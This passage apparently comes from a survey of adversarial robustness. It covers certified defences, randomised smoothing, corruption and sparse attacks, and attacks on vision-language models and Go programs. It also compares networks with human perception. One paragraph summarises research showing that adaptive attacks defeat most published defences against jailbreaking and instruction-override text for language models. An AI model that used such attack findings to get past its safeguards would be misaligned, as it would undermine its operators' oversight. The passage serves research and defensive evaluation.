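A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer on a particular image. Certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct answer and a certificate, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the strongest known attack.

One method calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take. If one pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and another from 0.1 to 0.3, their difference is between 0.1 and 0.5. Repeating this for every unit gives a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the pixel ranges can cause a misclassification. The ranges soon become too wide because the method ignores how units depend on each other. If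 two units both copy a pixel between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the calculation gives −0.2 to 0.2.

Another method is to design the network so that its robustness can be proved. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used units whose outputs can't change by more than the largest change in any of their inputs. If the top score leads by more than 2ε, no permitted perturbation can change which class scores highest. They certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, far below the best network's 74% accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy was only about 55%, because the restriction also limits how well the network can fit the data.

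Larger networks can use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, r is about 0.5. Because the tester can only estimate p from a finite number of copies, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

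Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise that the certification method adds to each image before classification. But changing every pixel of an ImageNet crop by 4/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 6.1. If every pixel changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about 0.33/255 per pixel.

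Stronger noise can't easily close this gap. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation. A radius of 6.1 would therefore need a standard deviation of 1.6, and noise that strong overwhelms pixel values between 0 and 1.

### Changes outside the ℓ∞ budget

An ℓ∞ budget describes an attacker who can adjust every pixel precisely but only slightly, and many real changes to an image are different. When Croce and colleagues tested three ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog, the networks' accuracies were 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the corruptions in that CIFAR-10 test, but networks trained or compressed specifically to handle corruption do best. On the ImageNet version,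 one ℓ∞-robust network scored 36.1%, below the 39.5% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

An attacker might also change a few pixels by a large amount, as a sticker would. Scionis and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks don't cover such sparse changes. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced a new sparse attack and compared it with the standard sparse ensemble. In total across the paper's CIFAR-10 models, the new attack succeeded on 455 images that the ensemble missed and failed on 263 that the ensemble caught, so either method alone would have overstated robustness.

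An attacker can choose whichever kind of change works best. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and concludes that testing in several norms reveals worst-case failures that single-norm tests miss. High robust accuracy in one norm is therefore weak evidence of security. Testing with a single small perturbation budget can also greatly overstate a model's security, even though white-box tests can understate it because many real attackers don't have the weights.

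### Models that describe pictures

Training on huge collections of images and text hasn't removed the vulnerability to adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP still has it, and language models that use an image encoder of this type can inherit it.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on three open models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. The study asked each model what was in an ImageNet picture and compared its answers before and after the attack. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.002 to 0.005. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the largest budget is about 1.3 steps out of 255, a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The descriptions mostly kept their meaning at the smallest budgets but drifted from the originals towards the largest. Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions changed most and Gemma 3's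 least.

The attacker had access to the models' weights, and each test used 100 images. The scores measure how similar two descriptions are, not how often a description became wrong. The models have 4 to 7 billion weights, and larger commercial systems could behave differently. The results still show that a much more general model can be sensitive to changes too small to see.

### Go programs and language models

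Go programs have a similar weakness, although a small perturbation has no obvious meaning in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat one fixed opponent, KataGo, which plays better than any person. The program was a poor player in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did this by steering the game into unusual positions in which KataGo failed to detect that a large group of its stones was about to be captured. Human experts could also learn the strategy and win with it.

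Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, including training on adversarial games. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. The Go results matter because the attacks use only legal, visible moves, so the failures don't depend on imperceptible changes or an artificial pixel limit. Superhuman average performance did not prevent them.

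For language models, the usual concern is text that makes a model ignore its instructions or give answers it was trained to refuse. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't make an arbitrarily small change to them, and there is no accepted equivalent of ε. This makes robust accuracy hard to define and defences hard to compare. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each. Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of the defences had found success rates near zero. As with image classifiers, testing against fixed attacks had made the defences look much stronger than they were.

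### Comparison with people

Small perturbations can affect people too, as several experiments reviewed by Bartoldson and colleagues show. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that perturbations made using ordinary networks misled people who had only a limited time to look. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks, and their perturbations changed what people saw even without a time limit. Researchers often describe perturbations with such small ℓ2 norms as mostly unnoticeable.

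Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy with the cat perturbation more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps out of 255. The effect was a slight bias in a forced choice, whereas a perturbation of that size makes an undefended network confidently name the wrong object.

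If robust networks and people were sensitive to the same changes, they might also categorize images the same way. Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with four robust ImageNet networks. For each pair of networks, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes. The search didn't use gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements for each of the 1,008 images.

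Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of its own controversial images, while the majority of other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because each person's choice always matched exactly one network in a pair. But no network did much better than the others. If one had shared people's category boundaries, it would have matched their choices on most of its images, and the others would have scored well below 50%.

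Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the images, give a fairer measure. Their labels matched people's 67.3% of the time, clearly above chance but well below the 81.3% agreement between people. This result concerns how networks categorise unusual images rather than how easily a perturbation fools them, because the pictures aren't slightly altered photographs. It shows that a network can resist small changes without categorising objects as people do.

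Nobody has measured human robustness by the standard used for networks. A white-box attacker can compute a network's exact gradient for every image and try thousands of changes. Researchers attack people only indirectly, with perturbations made for networks, and can show each person relatively few pictures. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robustness for both networks and people, but the bound is probably much looser for people.
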